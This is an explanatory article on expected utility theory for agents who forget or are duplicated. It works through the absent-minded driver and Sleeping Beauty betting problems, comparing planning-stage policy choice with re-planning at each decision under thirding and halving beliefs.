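# Choosing a policy or choosing each decision: expected utility for agents who forget or are duplicated

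## Decisions by agents who forget or are copied

Expected utility theory ranks options by the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An agent who expects to make several decisions can apply the theory in advance to choose a policy, which is a rule that fixes what it does (possibly at random) in every situation it can distinguish. Or it can wait and apply the theory to choose an act each time a decision comes up. The two methods lead to the same choices if the agent remembers everything, but they can conflict if it forgets or is copied. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about which method to use in those cases.

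### The driver and Sleeping Beauty

Most of the argument is about two examples. One is from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. He is absent-minded, so when he comes to an intersection he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this while he is still in the bar, and he cannot use notes or any other device to keep count. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who doubt anyone could confuse two exits imagine the seventeenth exit instead.

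The other story is the version of Sleeping Beauty that Elga (2000) made famous in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her briefly on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that sends her back to sleep and makes her forget the waking, so her beliefs return to what they were just before the experiment began. Beauty knows all this in advance. Elga asks how strongly she should believe, when she first wakes, that the coin landed heads.

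That question is about belief, but it becomes one about choice when Beauty is offered a bet. In an example from Winkler's *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), each time she wakes she can accept a bet that loses her $3 if the coin landed heads and wins her $2 if it landed tails. If she accepts every time, she ends the experiment down $3 on heads and up $4 on tails, because on tails she takes the bet twice.

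The driver's own action determines whether he faces a second decision, since he never reaches the second intersection if he exits at the first, whereas Beauty's wakings depend only on the coin and not on how she answers a bet. A driver at the first intersection has not forgotten anything yet, and neither has Beauty on Monday, since the researchers give her the drug only afterwards. But neither of them can rule out being at the later point. Elga notes that the drug need not exist, provided that Beauty believes the set-up is as he describes it.

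### Terms

A decision tree is a diagram of every course a problem can take. At each branching point, or node, either the agent chooses a branch or chance determines it. Each branch at a chance node has a probability, and each complete path through the tree ends in a payoff.

An information set is a group of decision nodes that the agent cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at every node in the set, since otherwise the agent could use its options to tell the nodes apart. The driver's two intersections form one information set, and so do Beauty's three possible wakings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails). Halpern and Pass caution in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that an agent who uses different strategies at two nodes of one information set will know different things at each, so the set may not describe everything the agent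 knows.

An agent has perfect recall if, within each information set, every node follows the same sequence of the agent's own earlier information sets and actions. Such an agent never forgets what it knew or did. An agent has imperfect recall if this condition fails for at least one information set. It fails for the driver because both intersections are in the same information set, but he reaches the first with no earlier decisions and the second after deciding to continue at the first.

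Absent-mindedness is the form of imperfect recall in which a single path passes through the same information set more than once. The driver is absent-minded in this sense, and so is Beauty when the coin lands tails. Someone who forgets the result of a coin toss before making a single decision is not absent-minded.

Policies, which game theorists usually call strategies, can be pure, mixed or behavioural. A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set, and the agent takes that action every time it is there. The driver therefore has only two pure strategies, always exit and always continue. With a mixed strategy, the agent chooses a pure strategy at random, once, at the start. The driver might toss a coin in the bar to choose between his two, but he would then do the same thing at both intersections. A behavioural strategy assigns probabilities to the actions at each information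 set, and the agent randomises afresh every time it arrives there. A driver who continues with probability p at each intersection may pass the first exit and then turn off at the second, which no pure or mixed strategy allows.

The distinction between mixed and behavioural strategies hardly matters with perfect recall. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability (as stated in Foo and Schipper).

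The planning stage is the time before the experiment starts, when the driver is still in the bar and Beauty has not yet fallen asleep. A policy's ex ante expected utility is the expected payoff that the agent calculates for it at this stage. The action stage is any moment during the experiment when the agent must act. The agent may then also need a self-locating belief, which is a belief about which decision point or time it is at, or which copy it is.

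Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about what to count at the action stage. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it causes. A causal decision theorist in Beauty's position treats her decisions at other wakings as fixed, because nothing she does now can influence them. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what the agent should expect on learning that she performs it. An evidential decision theorist may reason that if she accepts a bet now, she very probably accepts it at her other waking too. Winkler compares the case to identical twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Twins who have always chosen alike will cooperate if they reason evidentially and betray each other if they reason causally.

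### Why the question does not arise with full memory

An agent who remembers her earlier choices and what she has learned will still want to follow her best plan when the time comes to act, as in this example. A traveller can take a train, which is worth 4.5 to her for certain, or board a bus. The road is equally likely to be clear or jammed. Once on the bus, she hears a traffic report that is right three times out of four, then decides whether to stay on or get off and walk. Staying is worth 8 if the road is clear and 0 if it is jammed. Walking is worth 4 either way. She can't see the road before deciding, but she remembers boarding and what the report said.

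At the planning stage she can list every policy and compute its ex ante expected utility.

| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Take the train | 4.5 |
| Board; stay after a good report, walk after a bad one | 5 |
| Board; stay whatever the report | 4 |
| Board; walk whatever the report | 4 |
| Board; walk after a good report, stay after a bad one | 3 |

The best plan is to board, then stay if the report is good and walk if it is bad. If she boards and the report is good, the road is clear with probability 3/4, so staying is worth 3/4 × 8 = 6 and walking is worth 4. She stays, as planned. If the report is bad, the road is clear with probability 1/4, so staying is worth 1/4 × 8 = 2 and walking is still worth 4. She walks, as planned.

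The agreement does not depend on the particular numbers. The plan's value of 5 is the sum of 1/2 × 6 for the good report and 1/2 × 4 for the bad one, and each term depends on only one of her later decisions. Staying after a bad report would lower the value by 2 in her calculation on the bus and by 1/2 × 2 = 1 in her calculation at home. The two calculations differ only by the factor 1/2, the probability of hearing a bad report, which is the same whether she stays or walks. So if a change looked better to her on the bus, it would also have looked better at home, and the best plan would already include it.

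Piccione and Rubinstein cite the general version of this as a well-known result. They call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches, no other strategy for the remainder of the problem has a higher expected payoff. For an agent with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal at the planning stage if and only if it is time consistent.

The argument depends on memory in two ways. First, memory ensures that no path crosses an information set twice, so the probability of reaching the set cannot depend on what the agent does there. Second, it ensures that the traveller can reach the situations that follow a bad report only through a bad report, so she can revise that part of her plan without affecting the rest. Uncertainty alone does not undermine the argument, which holds even though the traveller does not know the state of the road when she decides and each of her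 information sets on the bus contains two nodes.

The driver lacks her protection because his chance of being at the second intersection depends on how likely he was to continue at the first, and he makes both decisions by the same rule. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that this is hard to reconcile with the theory of Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms underlie much of modern expected utility theory. Savage's states of the world are independent of the agent's acts, so "being at the second intersection" cannot be one of them.

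### A person, a team or a set of copies

The definition of a decision tree does not require the nodes to belong to one continuous person with a bad memory. The forgetful individual is the common reading, and even that reading covers more than forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might have a perfect picture of every intersection in his mind and still be unable to infer that this one is the seventeenth. His limitation is in inference rather than memory, which brings the problem close to the study of bounded rationality, the theory of agents with limited capacity to reason.

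A second reading treats the decision maker as an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act on different occasions. Piccione and Rubinstein report that the mathematician John Isbell took this approach in 1957. The agents may be unable to communicate, or the organisation may have to keep their instructions simple. The driver's problem fits this reading if a haulage firm posts one employee at each exit and gives both the same instructions, without telling either which exit it is. Those instructions are the firm's policy. The second employee acts only if the first has waved the lorry on, and the firm collects 0, 4 or 1. The tree, the information set and the payoffs are exactly the driver's, even though nobody in the firm forgets anything.

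A third reading involves copies. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that a villain who learns that someone has duplicated him should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original. In a similar version of Sleeping Beauty, if the coin lands tails, the researchers duplicate Beauty on Sunday night and wake both copies in separate, identical rooms on Monday, instead of waking her again on Tuesday. Beauty still faces three possible wakings that she cannot tell apart, one after heads and two after tails. A tree has to place one copy's decision after the other's even though they act at the same time, but the order does not matter as long as neither learns what the other did.

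All these cases have the same formal structure, but intuitions about them may differ. Somebody has to write the firm's card, so the planning stage looks like the natural place for a team to decide, whereas a driver alone in his car seems free to reconsider. The tree also assigns a single payoff to each complete path. This is unproblematic for a team with a common purpose and for one person over two days, but for copies it assumes that they all care about the same overall result, which they might not.

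### Origins

Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, in the paper that gave games in tree form their standard treatment. According to *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2020), he imagined one agent for each information set, to "personalize the interpretation", but did not let an information set contain two moves on the same path. Under that rule, the absent-minded driver's problem does not count as a game. Isbell did consider such cases, and Piccione and Rubinstein credit him with proving that a behavioural strategy can do strictly better than every pure strategy only in games with absent-mindedness.

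After that, game theorists mostly left imperfect recall alone, and Piccione and Rubinstein counted only a handful of papers on it over the next four decades. Their own paper revived the subject, and *Games and Economic Behavior* devoted much of a volume to the absent-minded driver. Without perfect recall, mixed and behavioural strategies are not equivalent and standard results about equilibrium no longer hold. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) also trace these failures to conceptual problems that already arise with a single player.

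The origins of the Sleeping Beauty problem are more complicated. Winkler writes that Elga extracted it from the fifth example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. In that example, a chance move leads to either one or two indistinguishable decision points, but the agent reaches the last of them only if it chooses to continue. The example therefore matches Beauty's situation exactly only for an agent who always continues. Elga also credits unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, where the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who named the problem, first encountered examples of this kind.

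Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, discusses the related cases of duplicated brains and an enormous hotel with a drugged sleeper in every room. In the hard version of the hotel game, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern fixed in advance. In the easy version they wake everyone. Zuboff argues that, on the ordinary view of persons, a sleeper who wakes should infer that the game was easy, because waking in the hard game would be extraordinarily lucky. His own view is that all conscious beings are the same person. On that view waking is no evidence that the game was easy, because that person wakes in either version. He still recommends acting as though it was easy, because of the policy's results across all the wakings. Consistently guessing "easy" makes a great many wakers right if the guess is correct and very few wrong if it is not.

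Elga's 2000 paper brought the Sleeping Beauty problem to the attention of philosophers generally. David Lewis was the first to challenge his answer, and by Winkler's estimate about a hundred articles followed. Most of them are about what Beauty should believe. The older question, which Piccione and Rubinstein raised about the absent-minded driver, is what she should do, and whether she should decide before she falls asleep or each time she wakes.

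## How a policy is scored before the experiment

At the planning stage, an agent can score a policy by listing every way the experiment could end, working out how likely each ending is under the policy, and averaging the payoffs with those probabilities. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, write this as

U(x) = Σ u(z) · P(z | x)

where x is the policy, z is a complete path through the decision tree, u(z) is the payoff at the end of that path, and the sum covers all the paths. P(z | x) is the product of the probabilities of the branches along the path. Chance fixes some of these and the policy fixes the rest. If a path crosses the same information set twice, the policy's probabilities for that set enter the product twice.

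The formula contains no self-locating belief, because the agent doing the calculation knows that it is at the start. Exactly one complete path will occur, so the probabilities of the paths add up to 1. People who disagree about how strongly Beauty should believe in heads when she wakes will still agree on the score of each policy, as long as they agree on the payoffs and agree that the coin is fair.

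### The driver's best policy

If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, his trip can end in three ways.

| Where he ends up | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area (first exit) | 1 − p | 0 |
| Home (second exit) | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Motel (neither exit) | p² | 1 |

His ex ante expected utility is therefore

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the score is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Always exiting scores 0 and always continuing scores 1, so the best policy is to randomize. Any p between 1/3 and 1 beats both of these pure policies. For example, tossing a fair coin at each intersection scores 1.25.

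The best policy, p = 2/3, gives him a lower chance of getting home than p = 1/2 does. That chance is p(1 − p), which is 2/9 at p = 2/3 and peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. He should still continue more than half the time, because he gets 1 if he drives too far and 0 if he turns off too early.

All this assumes that the driver can randomise. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call the availability of randomising devices "not at all obvious" and point out that a choice is rational only relative to a given set of alternatives. If the driver has no coin or similar device, his best policy is to continue at both intersections.

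### When fresh randomisation helps

U(p) contains a square because the driver passes through one information set twice. More visits raise the power. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent meets the same information set up to three times. Continuing every time yields a utility of 1, continuing twice and then exiting yields 10, and exiting earlier yields 0. If the agent continues with probability c each time, the policy's score is c³ + 10c²(1 − c) = 10c² − 9c³. The best pure policy again scores 1, but continuing with probability 20/27 scores about 1.83.

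Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof of Isbell's result that fresh randomisation can beat every pure policy only if there is absent-mindedness. Take a problem without absent-mindedness and any behavioural strategy for it. Pick one information set and hold the agent's behaviour fixed everywhere else. Every path crosses the chosen set at most once, so the probability of a path contains at most one of the probabilities that the agent assigns there. The score must then have the form

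U = g₀ + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₙgₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are the probabilities of the n actions available at the set. The g's depend on the payoffs, on chance and on what the agent does elsewhere, but not on the b's. Since the b's add up to 1, the score is g₀ plus a weighted average of g₁ to gₙ, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. So the agent loses nothing by always taking the action with the largest g. Now repeat this at each of the other information sets in turn, working out the g's afresh each time. The score never falls, and the agent ends up with a pure policy at least as good as the strategy it started with.

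The argument fails for the driver at the step about paths. To get home, the driver must choose "continue" once and "exit" once at the same information set, so the score includes the term p(1 − p), which is not a weighted average of its values at p = 0 and p = 1.

Conversely, if a tree has absent-mindedness, we can always choose payoffs that make randomising strictly better. Some path crosses an information set twice, and since the agent has at least two actions there, we can pick a path on which it acts differently on the two visits. If that path has payoff 1 and every other path has payoff 0, every pure policy scores 0 because none can follow that path, while any behavioural strategy that gives each action positive probability scores more than 0.

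The converse guarantees only that such payoffs exist. If home were worth 2 or less and the other payoffs were unchanged, the driver's best policy would be to always continue. In another example from Piccione and Rubinstein, the agent passes through one information set twice and then a different one once. It gets 1 for choosing left all three times, 3 for choosing left, right, right, and 0 otherwise. If it chooses left with probability q at the repeated set and r at the other, the score is q²r + 3q(1 − q)(1 − r). The agent visits the second set only once, so by the argument above we need only check r = 1 and r = 0. These give q², which is at most 1, and 3q(1 − q), which is at most 3/4. So the best policy is to choose left every time, even though the agent is absent-minded.

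McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give a related result about which policies can be uniquely best for some combination of environment and goal. Among all policies, including those that use unlimited memory, these are exactly the deterministic ones. A random policy can also be uniquely best when only memoryless policies are compared, as in their example based on the absent-minded driver.

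Tewolde and colleagues also report that, because an agent can visit an information set repeatedly, an imperfect-recall problem can represent the maximisation of any polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1. For example, 2x²y − 3xyz is the expected utility in the following problem, where x, y and z are the probabilities of continuing at three information sets. A fair coin sends the agent down one of two branches. On the first, it meets the x set twice and the y set once, and gains 4 if it continues throughout. On the second, it meets each set once and loses 6 if it continues throughout. Every other path gives 0. The first branch therefore contributes half of 4x²y, and the second subtracts half of 6xyz. Scoring a given policy is easy, but finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance.

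### One toss at the start, and signals that differ

Tossing a coin in the bar doesn't help the driver. If he uses it to choose "always continue" with probability m and "always exit" otherwise, he scores m × 1 + (1 − m) × 0 = m, which is at most 1. With or without perfect recall, a mixed strategy's score is a weighted average of the scores of pure policies, so it cannot beat the best of them.

To get home, the driver has to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second. Separate tosses sometimes produce that combination, but signals that always differed would produce it more often. For example, one exit might have a sign reading "continue" and the other a sign reading "exit", with both arrangements equally likely. A driver who obeys the signs gets home half the time and ends up in the disastrous area the other half, so his score is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2.

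In *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem*, the physicists Cabello and Calsamiglia propose creating such signals with a pair of entangled particles, one at each exit, whose measurements always give opposite results. They reject ordinary signs because the driver might know how they were arranged, and then reading one would tell him where he was. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, the result of a measurement is not settled until he makes it.

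They also show that 2 is the most he can get if "continue" is equally likely to be the signal at either exit. Let s be the probability that the signals are "continue" at the first exit and "exit" at the second. For "continue" to be equally likely at both, the reverse arrangement must also have probability s, so s is at most 1/2. The first arrangement contributes 4s to his expected payoff, and the reverse contributes nothing. In the remaining cases, which have total probability 1 − 2s, he gets at most 1. His expected payoff is therefore at most 4s + (1 − 2s) = 1 + 2s, which cannot exceed 2 because s is at most 1/2.

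Kak (2017), in *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux*, objects that it is unfair to compare this with the 4/3 available to an unaided driver, because a car that counted exits would do as well without quantum physics. The objection seems right, at least in that the signals change the problem by giving the driver two information sets instead of one. An obedient driver reaches the second exit only after a "continue" at the first, and the second signal must then be "exit". So if he gets "continue", he can work out that he is at the first exit.

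A score of 2 is also possible in a version by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. If one always exits and the other always continues, the average payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the original driver cannot achieve this. He has one rule for both intersections, and with independent tosses the highest average payoff from any such rule is 4/3.

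### Tickets for Sleeping Beauty

Beauty's problem is easier to score because her choices have no effect on how often she wakes. Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is always to buy, she loses x on heads. On tails she buys two tickets and makes 2(1 − x). The score is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

which is also the value that Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives for such a ticket. Never buying scores 0, so she should plan to buy if the price is below 2/3.

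Now suppose the researchers offer the ticket at every waking, but charge for and honour only the one she buys on Monday. If she always buys, she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. This policy scores 1/2 − x, so she should plan to pay at most 1/2.

These limits match the probabilities of tails that thirders and halfers recommend, but both calculations used only a probability of 1/2 for tails. The limits differ because tails pays out twice in one case and once in the other. Armstrong describes the same ambiguity in long-run frequencies, which depend on whether we count wakings or runs of the experiment. In 1,000 runs, the coin lands tails about 500 times, and those runs produce about 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 wakings. A ticket settled at each waking therefore pays out at about two-thirds of wakings, while a ticket settled once per run pays out in about half of runs. So a policy's score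 doesn't by itself determine what Beauty should believe when she wakes, and we can't calculate the score until we know how her stakes repeat. Whether a package of bets guarantees a loss also depends on how the stakes repeat.

Whether every bet counts or only Monday's can determine whether a bet is worth taking. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* uses the same bet as Winkler, which wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Accepting it at every waking scores 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 3, an expected gain of 50 cents. If only the Monday bet counts, accepting scores 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3, an expected loss of 50 cents.

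The number of bets can also depend on how far the agent gets on a journey. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger who cannot tell two intersections apart and can buy a $30 ticket at each. The car turns off with probability 1/2 at each intersection, and every ticket pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the road. A single ticket bought before setting out is worth 1/4 × 100 − 30 = −5 dollars on average, but the policy of buying at every intersection scores +5. The ticket at the first intersection still loses $5 on average, but the one at the second gains $20 on average and is bought half the time, so the total is −5 + 1/2 × 20 = 5 dollars.

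In all these bets, the effect of buying one ticket does not depend on whether the agent buys another. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) calls a Sleeping Beauty game additive if it has this property and Beauty's actions do not change how often she wakes or what she knows when she does. A policy's score in such a game is a sum with one term for each waking under each coin result. Randomising therefore gains her nothing, even though she is absent-minded. If she buys the original ticket with probability q at each waking, she scores q(1 − 1.5x), which is highest at q = 1 or q = 0.

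This fails under a slightly different settlement rule. Suppose the researchers settle exactly one ticket, at a price of 1/2, if Beauty bought at least once. Always buying and never buying both score 0. If she tosses a fair coin at each waking to decide, she buys with probability 1/2 on heads, for an average loss of 1/4. On tails she buys at least once with probability 3/4, for an average gain of 3/8. Her score is half the difference, or 1/16.

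In Conitzer's Three Awakenings game, whose rules include no coin toss, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Always pressing Left is the better pure policy because it scores $200, while always pressing Right scores $100. But if she can randomise, pressing Right with a probability of about 0.15 at each waking raises her score to about $221, because it gives her a reasonable chance of pressing Right exactly once.

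## How re-planning on awakening departs from the plan

A driver who worked out his best policy in the bar can work it out again when he reaches an intersection. The new calculation can favour a different policy, even though he already knew he would reach at least one intersection and he values the three destinations exactly as before. Piccione and Rubinstein called this the paradox of the absent-minded driver.

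### A driver who cannot randomise

A driver without a coin plans to continue at both intersections and spend the night at the motel, which is worth 1.

He then reaches an intersection. His plan takes him through two, and he has no reason to think this is one rather than the other, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 2. If he continues as planned, he gets 1 either way, so exiting appears to have twice the expected payoff.

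A driver who acts on this reasoning will exit at the first intersection and end up in the disastrous area every time. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the reasoning also undermines itself. Someone who exits whenever he sees an intersection never reaches the second one, so if he is about to exit, he should conclude that he is at the first, where continuing is better. But if he is going to continue, he may well be at the second, so exiting looks better again.

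The driver departs from his plan even though his tastes have not changed and he has not learned how some chance event turned out, which were the usual reasons in the cases economists already knew. Piccione and Rubinstein see a clash between two principles that both seem reasonable. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless his information or preferences change, so the driver should continue. The other is that a person should always maximise his expected payoff given what he now believes, so the driver should exit.

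### What the driver should believe about where he is

Assigning probability 1/2 to each intersection seemed natural because the driver was certain to pass both. If he randomises, he may never reach the second, so he needs a rule for turning his policy into a belief about which intersection he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein define two such rules, which correspond to thirding and halving in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

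Thirding weights each decision point by the probability of reaching it and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. For a decision point h in an information set X,

P(at h, given X) = P(reaching h) / Σ P(reaching h′)

where the sum covers all the decision points h′ in X. The driver reaches the first intersection with probability 1 and the second with probability p, so

P(first) = 1 / (1 + p)

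This is the long-run share of his intersection visits that are to the first one. If he makes 300 trips with p = 2/3, he will reach the first intersection 300 times and the second about 200 times, so the share is 3/5. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but its denominator is the average number of intersections he visits per trip, which can be greater than 1 and so is not a probability.

Halving keeps the probability of each complete path and divides it equally among the decision points on that path. The driver exits at the first intersection with probability 1 − p, and all of that goes to the first. With probability p he visits both, and each gets half. So

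P(first) = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

Of the 300 trips, about 100 end at the first exit and 200 go on to the second. Halving counts all of the 100 and half of the 200 toward the first intersection, so its probability is 200/300, or 2/3.

The rules agree if p is 0 or 1, and they always agree in problems without absent-mindedness, where both reduce to Bayes' rule. Piccione and Rubinstein use thirding in most of their analysis. They support it with long-run frequencies and with an argument that treats the time as something else the agent is unsure about. In the driver's case, there are two equally likely moments. At the earlier one he is at the first intersection. At the later one he is at the second with probability p, and otherwise he has already left the highway. Seeing an intersection rules out this last possibility, leaving weights of 1/2 and p/2, so the probability that he is at the first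 intersection is again 1/(1 + p). Piccione and Rubinstein also find halving reasonable and say they have no firm view about which rule is right.

### Revising the whole policy

If the driver can randomize again, he leaves the bar planning to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. In whole-policy re-planning, he reconsiders at an intersection and assumes that the probability he chooses will apply both there and at any later intersection.

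Let α be his probability of being at the first intersection. If he is there, the whole trip is still ahead of him, so a policy p is worth its ex ante expected utility, 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 4 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p, which comes to 4 − 3p. The value of the policy as he now sees it is

V(p) = α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

Under thirding, the plan of 2/3 gives him α = 3/5. If he holds that belief fixed while he compares policies, V(p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p². His original plan is worth 8/5, but V(p) has a maximum of 9/5 at p = 1/3. He therefore wants to halve his chance of continuing. Making that change in the bar would lower his expected score from 4/3 to 1.

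In the bar, the driver takes into account that he must continue at the first intersection to benefit from exiting at the second, and that a lower p makes this less likely. On the road, he thinks there is a 2/5 chance that he is already at the second intersection. He treats that chance as fixed whichever policy he considers, so exiting more often seems less harmful than it did in the bar.

For a general α, the best choice is p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or p = 0 if α is below 3/7. This equals the planned 2/3 only if α = 1, so the driver will stick to his plan only if he is sure he has not yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein consider that belief unreasonable for someone whose plan gives him a good chance of reaching the second intersection.

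They add that the paradox does not depend on which belief rule the driver uses. With halving, the plan of 2/3 gives α = 2/3, and the best revision is p = 5/12, which raises his expected payoff, as he calculates it, from about 1.56 to 1.68. That calculation applies halving only to his location and leaves the coin's chances unchanged. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that a halfer must also adjust the coin's chances, and that the conflict then disappears.

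The conflict can also arise when the best plan is not random. In the earlier left-or-right problem, left-left-left is worth 1, left-right-right is worth 3, and every other sequence is worth 0. The best policy is always to choose left. But at the information set it visits twice, an agent following this policy will think it is equally likely to be on its first or second visit. Switching to "always right" gives 0 if this is the first visit and 3 if it is the second, an average of 1.5, which looks better than the 1 from always choosing left.

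Whether the driver departs from the plan depends on what he thinks he controls. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that their test of time consistency assumes he can commit himself to a future course of action, and that expecting to do so is naive if he knows he can revise the plan again later. They also show that p = 2/3 remains optimal if he revises only his present action and treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed.

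### The policy that survives re-planning

Suppose the driver switches to p = 1/3. Every intersection looks the same to him, so if he has already passed one, he presumably made the same switch there. His belief of 3/5 that he is at the first intersection assumed that he continues with probability 2/3, so he must revise it. With p = 1/3, the probability under thirding that he is at the first intersection is 3/4, and the best policy given that belief is p = 1/2. But if he adopts 1/2, his belief changes again.

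Putting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best choice shows where this leads. A driver who expects to continue with probability p will want to continue with probability

(7α − 3)/(6α) = 7/6 − (1 + p)/2 = 2/3 − p/2

If he starts from 2/3 and keeps revising, he moves to 1/3, 1/2, 5/12, 11/24 and so on. Each revision halves his distance from p = 4/9, the only policy he would not revise, which is the solution to p = 2/3 − p/2.

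The driver who adopts it exits with probability 5/9, and Piccione and Rubinstein identify this as the only time-consistent strategy in the problem. In other words, it is the only policy that is stable when he uses thirding and may change the whole policy at once. Its ex ante expected utility is

4 × 4/9 − 3 × 16/81 = 32/27 ≈ 1.19

which is a ninth less than the 4/3 he could have had. He gets home slightly more often than under the original plan, on about 25% of trips instead of 22%, but he also ends up in the disastrous area on 56% of them instead of 33%. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection would serve him better.

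That fair coin is the stable policy under halving, if the coin keeps its ordinary chances. With p = 1/2, halving gives α = 3/4, for which the best choice is again p = 1/2. The policy's score of 5/4 is still below 4/3.

### Letting the belief vary with the policy

So far the driver has formed a belief from the policy he expected to follow and then compared other policies with that belief held fixed. Schwarz regards this as a mistake on Piccione and Rubinstein's part, since the probability of being at the first intersection depends on the policy. If the driver recalculates α for every policy he considers, the value under thirding becomes

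V(p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

Its slope is zero when 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, so the peak is at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The policy seems to be worth about 1.67 there, and its ex ante score is about 1.28.

Either procedure can be defended. Holding the belief fixed makes sense if the driver thinks of his change of mind as something new. He reached his current intersection under the old policy, and nothing he decides now can move him to the other one. Recalculating makes sense if he takes his present choice as a sign of what he did at any earlier intersection, which is how Schwarz says an evidential decision theorist should reason. This second driver avoids the endless revisions because he evaluates each policy using the belief that fits it, but he still departs from the plan.

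The expression 8p − 6p² is twice the ex ante score U(p), because every trip that pays anything passes two intersections. If we wrote down the trip's eventual payoff at each intersection the driver visits, there would be 1 + p entries per trip on average, and they would add up to 2U(p) on average. So V(p) is the average payoff per intersection visited, whereas U(p) is the average payoff per trip. Exiting early looks less harmful in the average per intersection because a trip that ends at the first intersection, and pays 0, is counted once, while a trip that gets further is counted twice.

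The driver without a coin has no such conflict if his belief about which intersection he is at depends on his strategy. If he always exits, he must be at the first intersection, where exiting is worth 0. Always continuing is worth 1, so he sticks to his plan to continue.

| How the driver chooses | p | Value he sees when choosing | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
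| One revision on the road, thirding belief fixed at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| One revision on the road, halving belief fixed at 2/3 | 5/12 | 1.68 | 1.15 |
| Stable against whole-policy changes, thirding | 4/9 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| Stable against whole-policy changes, halving | 1/2 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Thirding belief recalculated for each policy | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |

(The halving rows leave the coin's chances unadjusted.)

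Each calculation on the road leads him to exit more often than he planned, which lowers his ex ante score. The policy p = 1/3 looks the most valuable to him when he chooses it, but it has the lowest score in the table.

### Why the same plan is worth more on the road

A related puzzle arises even if the driver never considers departing from his plan. The policy p = 2/3 is worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an intersection. Grove and Halpern (1997) concentrate on this difference in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*. Their driver would accept 4/3 in the bar as a fair price for giving up the trip, but would refuse the same offer as soon as he saw an exit, although he had been certain he would see one.

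Grove and Halpern answer that the expected value of a game in mid-play is not well defined for an absent-minded agent without further assumptions. As Piccione and Rubinstein summarise the argument, Grove and Halpern consider pairs of a complete path and a decision point on it, and compare two ways of assigning probabilities to these pairs. The results for the policy p = 2/3 are as follows.

| Destination | Intersections passed | Probability in the bar, and on the road with halving | Probability on the road with thirding |
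|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area (0) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Home (4) | 2 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel (1) | 2 | 4/9 | 8/15 |
| Expected payoff | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

Halving divides each path's probability among its decision points, so the destinations keep the probabilities they had in the bar and the plan keeps its value. Thirding gives every decision point on a path the path's full probability and then rescales the total, so longer trips gain weight and the value rises to 8/5. Grove and Halpern conclude that some reasonable assumptions remove the inconsistency, and that the assumptions supporting Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations also remove the appearance of paradox.

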